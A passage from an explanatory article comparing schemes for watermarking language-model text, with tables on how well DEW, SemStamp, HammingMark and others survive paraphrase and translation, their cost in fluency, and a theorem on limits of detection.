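to the candidate's logit. The product t · c is large when the two scrambled arrows point the same way. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, γ determines how quickly it reaches these limits, and λ sets the strength of the mark. The embedding for the preceding tokens comes from a model trained on many languages, so a German phrase should get nearly the same arrow as its English original.

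Schäfer and colleagues marked texts of 200 tokens and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase or translate them. The table gives detection rates at a nominal false positive rate of 1 per cent. A model judge also compared the marked texts, before editing, with unmarked ones. The last column is the share of cases in which it preferred the marked text minus the share in which it preferred the unmarked one.

| Scheme | Paraphrased | German | French | Preference |
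|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEW, λ = 2.0 | 35.2% | 43.8% | 24.3% | −4.6 |
| DEW, λ = 2.5 | 54.3% | 52.1% | 29.9% | −10.8 |
| Green list | 19.9% | 2.7% | 1.9% | −11.3 |
| SynthID-Text | 42.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% | −0.2 |
| k-SemStamp | 24.1% | 0.1% | 0.9% | +8.8 |

DEW does remarkably well on translations compared with the other schemes. Raising λ makes the mark more robust but lowers the judge's rating of the text, which is the usual trade-off. k-SemStamp, a successor to SemStamp, marks the meaning of sentences but still fails completely in German. The embedding in the version tested evidently placed German sentences far from their originals, so a mark in meaning can survive translation only into languages that the embedding handles well.

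Schäfer and colleagues caution that they set the threshold for the German translations on unmarked English texts, so nobody knows how many unmarked German texts would exceed it. At the looser threshold of 5 per cent, DEW detected 90.4 per cent of the German translations but only 83.1 per cent of the English paraphrases. It would be surprising if translation damaged the mark less than paraphrase did. German text may score higher on this detector whether or not it is marked. A publisher would have to run the detector on unmarked German market reports before accusing anyone.

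### What permitted regions cost

Suppose the next sentence of an article ought to say that sales fell in Germany, and the key doesn't permit the region for that meaning. The model has to say something else, perhaps about France, or put the point off. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Narrowing*, call this semantic narrowing and measure it by the natural acceptance

α = the probability that a sentence the unmarked model would write next is permitted.

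An unmarked model wrote 300 continuations for each of 100 prompts, and each scheme was checked for how many of these it would have accepted.

| Scheme | Natural acceptance | Drafts per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| SemStamp | 0.04 | 99.3 |
| k-SemStamp | 0.13 | 13.3 |
| SimMark | 0.34 | 8.1 |
| HammingMark | 0.58 | 2.2 |

SemStamp rejects 96 per cent of the sentences the model would naturally write. If it accepted 4 per cent of drafts for every prompt, it would need 25 drafts per sentence on average. It needed 99, so the share it accepts must be far smaller for some sentences. Schäfer and colleagues found that k-SemStamp reached its limit of 100 drafts for 2.1 per cent of sentences and then used a sentence that violated the watermarking rule.

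Sun and colleagues' remedy, HammingMark, gives each sentence an eight-bit code and accepts the next sentence if at least six bits of its code match the previous sentence's code. This permits 37 of the 256 possible codes. HammingMark accepted 58 per cent of natural continuations, compared with 15 per cent for a control scheme that permitted 37 codes chosen at random, because neighbouring sentences tend to be about similar things. The perplexity of its texts stayed within 0.3 of that of unmarked texts. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, one version of its detector found 82 to 97 per cent of marked texts after paraphrasing or rewriting.

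The gentler rule provides less evidence per sentence. If pairs in unmarked text fit the rule 58 per cent of the time, eight fitting pairs in a row still occur by chance in more than 1 per cent of texts. Nine are needed to bring the rate below 1 per cent (0.58⁹ ≈ 0.007). Texts that stick closely to one subject will fit the rule more often and so cause more false alarms.

Narrowing can also appear as repetition. When Huo and colleagues switched off SAMark's repetition filters, the model kept reusing permitted text, and 29 per cent of the four-word sequences in its output were repeats, compared with 5 per cent with the filters on.

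The problem is worst when the source material determines what the text must say. Sun and colleagues had a model summarise sets of news articles, then tested for watermarks at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. SemStamp's detection rate was 3 per cent before any editing, compared with 82 per cent on freely written web text. PMark was detected in 86 per cent of the summaries, but they shared less wording with the reference summaries than unmarked ones did, scoring 0.32 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. HammingMark was detected in 91 per cent, and its summaries scored 0.36, the same as unmarked ones. The score counts shared word sequences, so it doesn't measure factual accuracy.

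### Texts whose meaning is already fixed

Ai and He (2026), in *PASA*, prove how much this matters. Their own scheme groups tokens with similar meanings into clusters, uses the key to choose a cluster, and then picks a token within it at random, so that on average the model's probabilities stay the same. The theorem behind it covers every possible scheme. Suppose an attacker can turn a text into any other text with the same meaning, at no cost. Let P(k) be the probability that the model's text has meaning k, and α now the highest false positive rate that the detector may have on any text. If the mark leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the share of marked texts that even the best detector misses is at least

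the sum over all meanings k of max(P(k) − α, 0).

With a hundred equally likely meanings and α at 1 per cent, every term is zero and the detector can in principle catch everything. With ten meanings, each term is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09, so the terms sum to 0.90 and the detector misses 90 per cent. With a single meaning it misses 99 per cent, which is no better than flagging texts at random. Letting the mark distort the model's output lowers these miss rates, because the model may then produce some meanings more often than it otherwise would.

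A finished text already has a fixed meaning. Even if the publisher asks a model for 64 paraphrases of each sentence in the market report, the embeddings of faithful paraphrases will be close together and mostly in the same region. This closeness protects a SemStamp-style mark from a thief's paraphrases, but it also prevents the publisher from adding the mark by paraphrase. Any paraphrase that does land in another region has probably changed what the analyst said.

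The publisher can get round this only by letting the content vary a little, and the author has to decide where. Atallah's scheme of 2002 did something similar by adding or dropping a detail such as "Leeds-based". An analyst might mark ten true but dispensable details, such as last year's comparison figure or the town where a company has its head office, and each subscriber would get a different selection. Ten details again give 1,024 versions. A paraphrase or translation that keeps the details keeps the mark, and the publisher can read it without any software. A summary would drop most of the details, and a thief who compares two copies will see where they differ. Subscribers also receive slightly different reports, so the list should not include any detail that a reader might act on.
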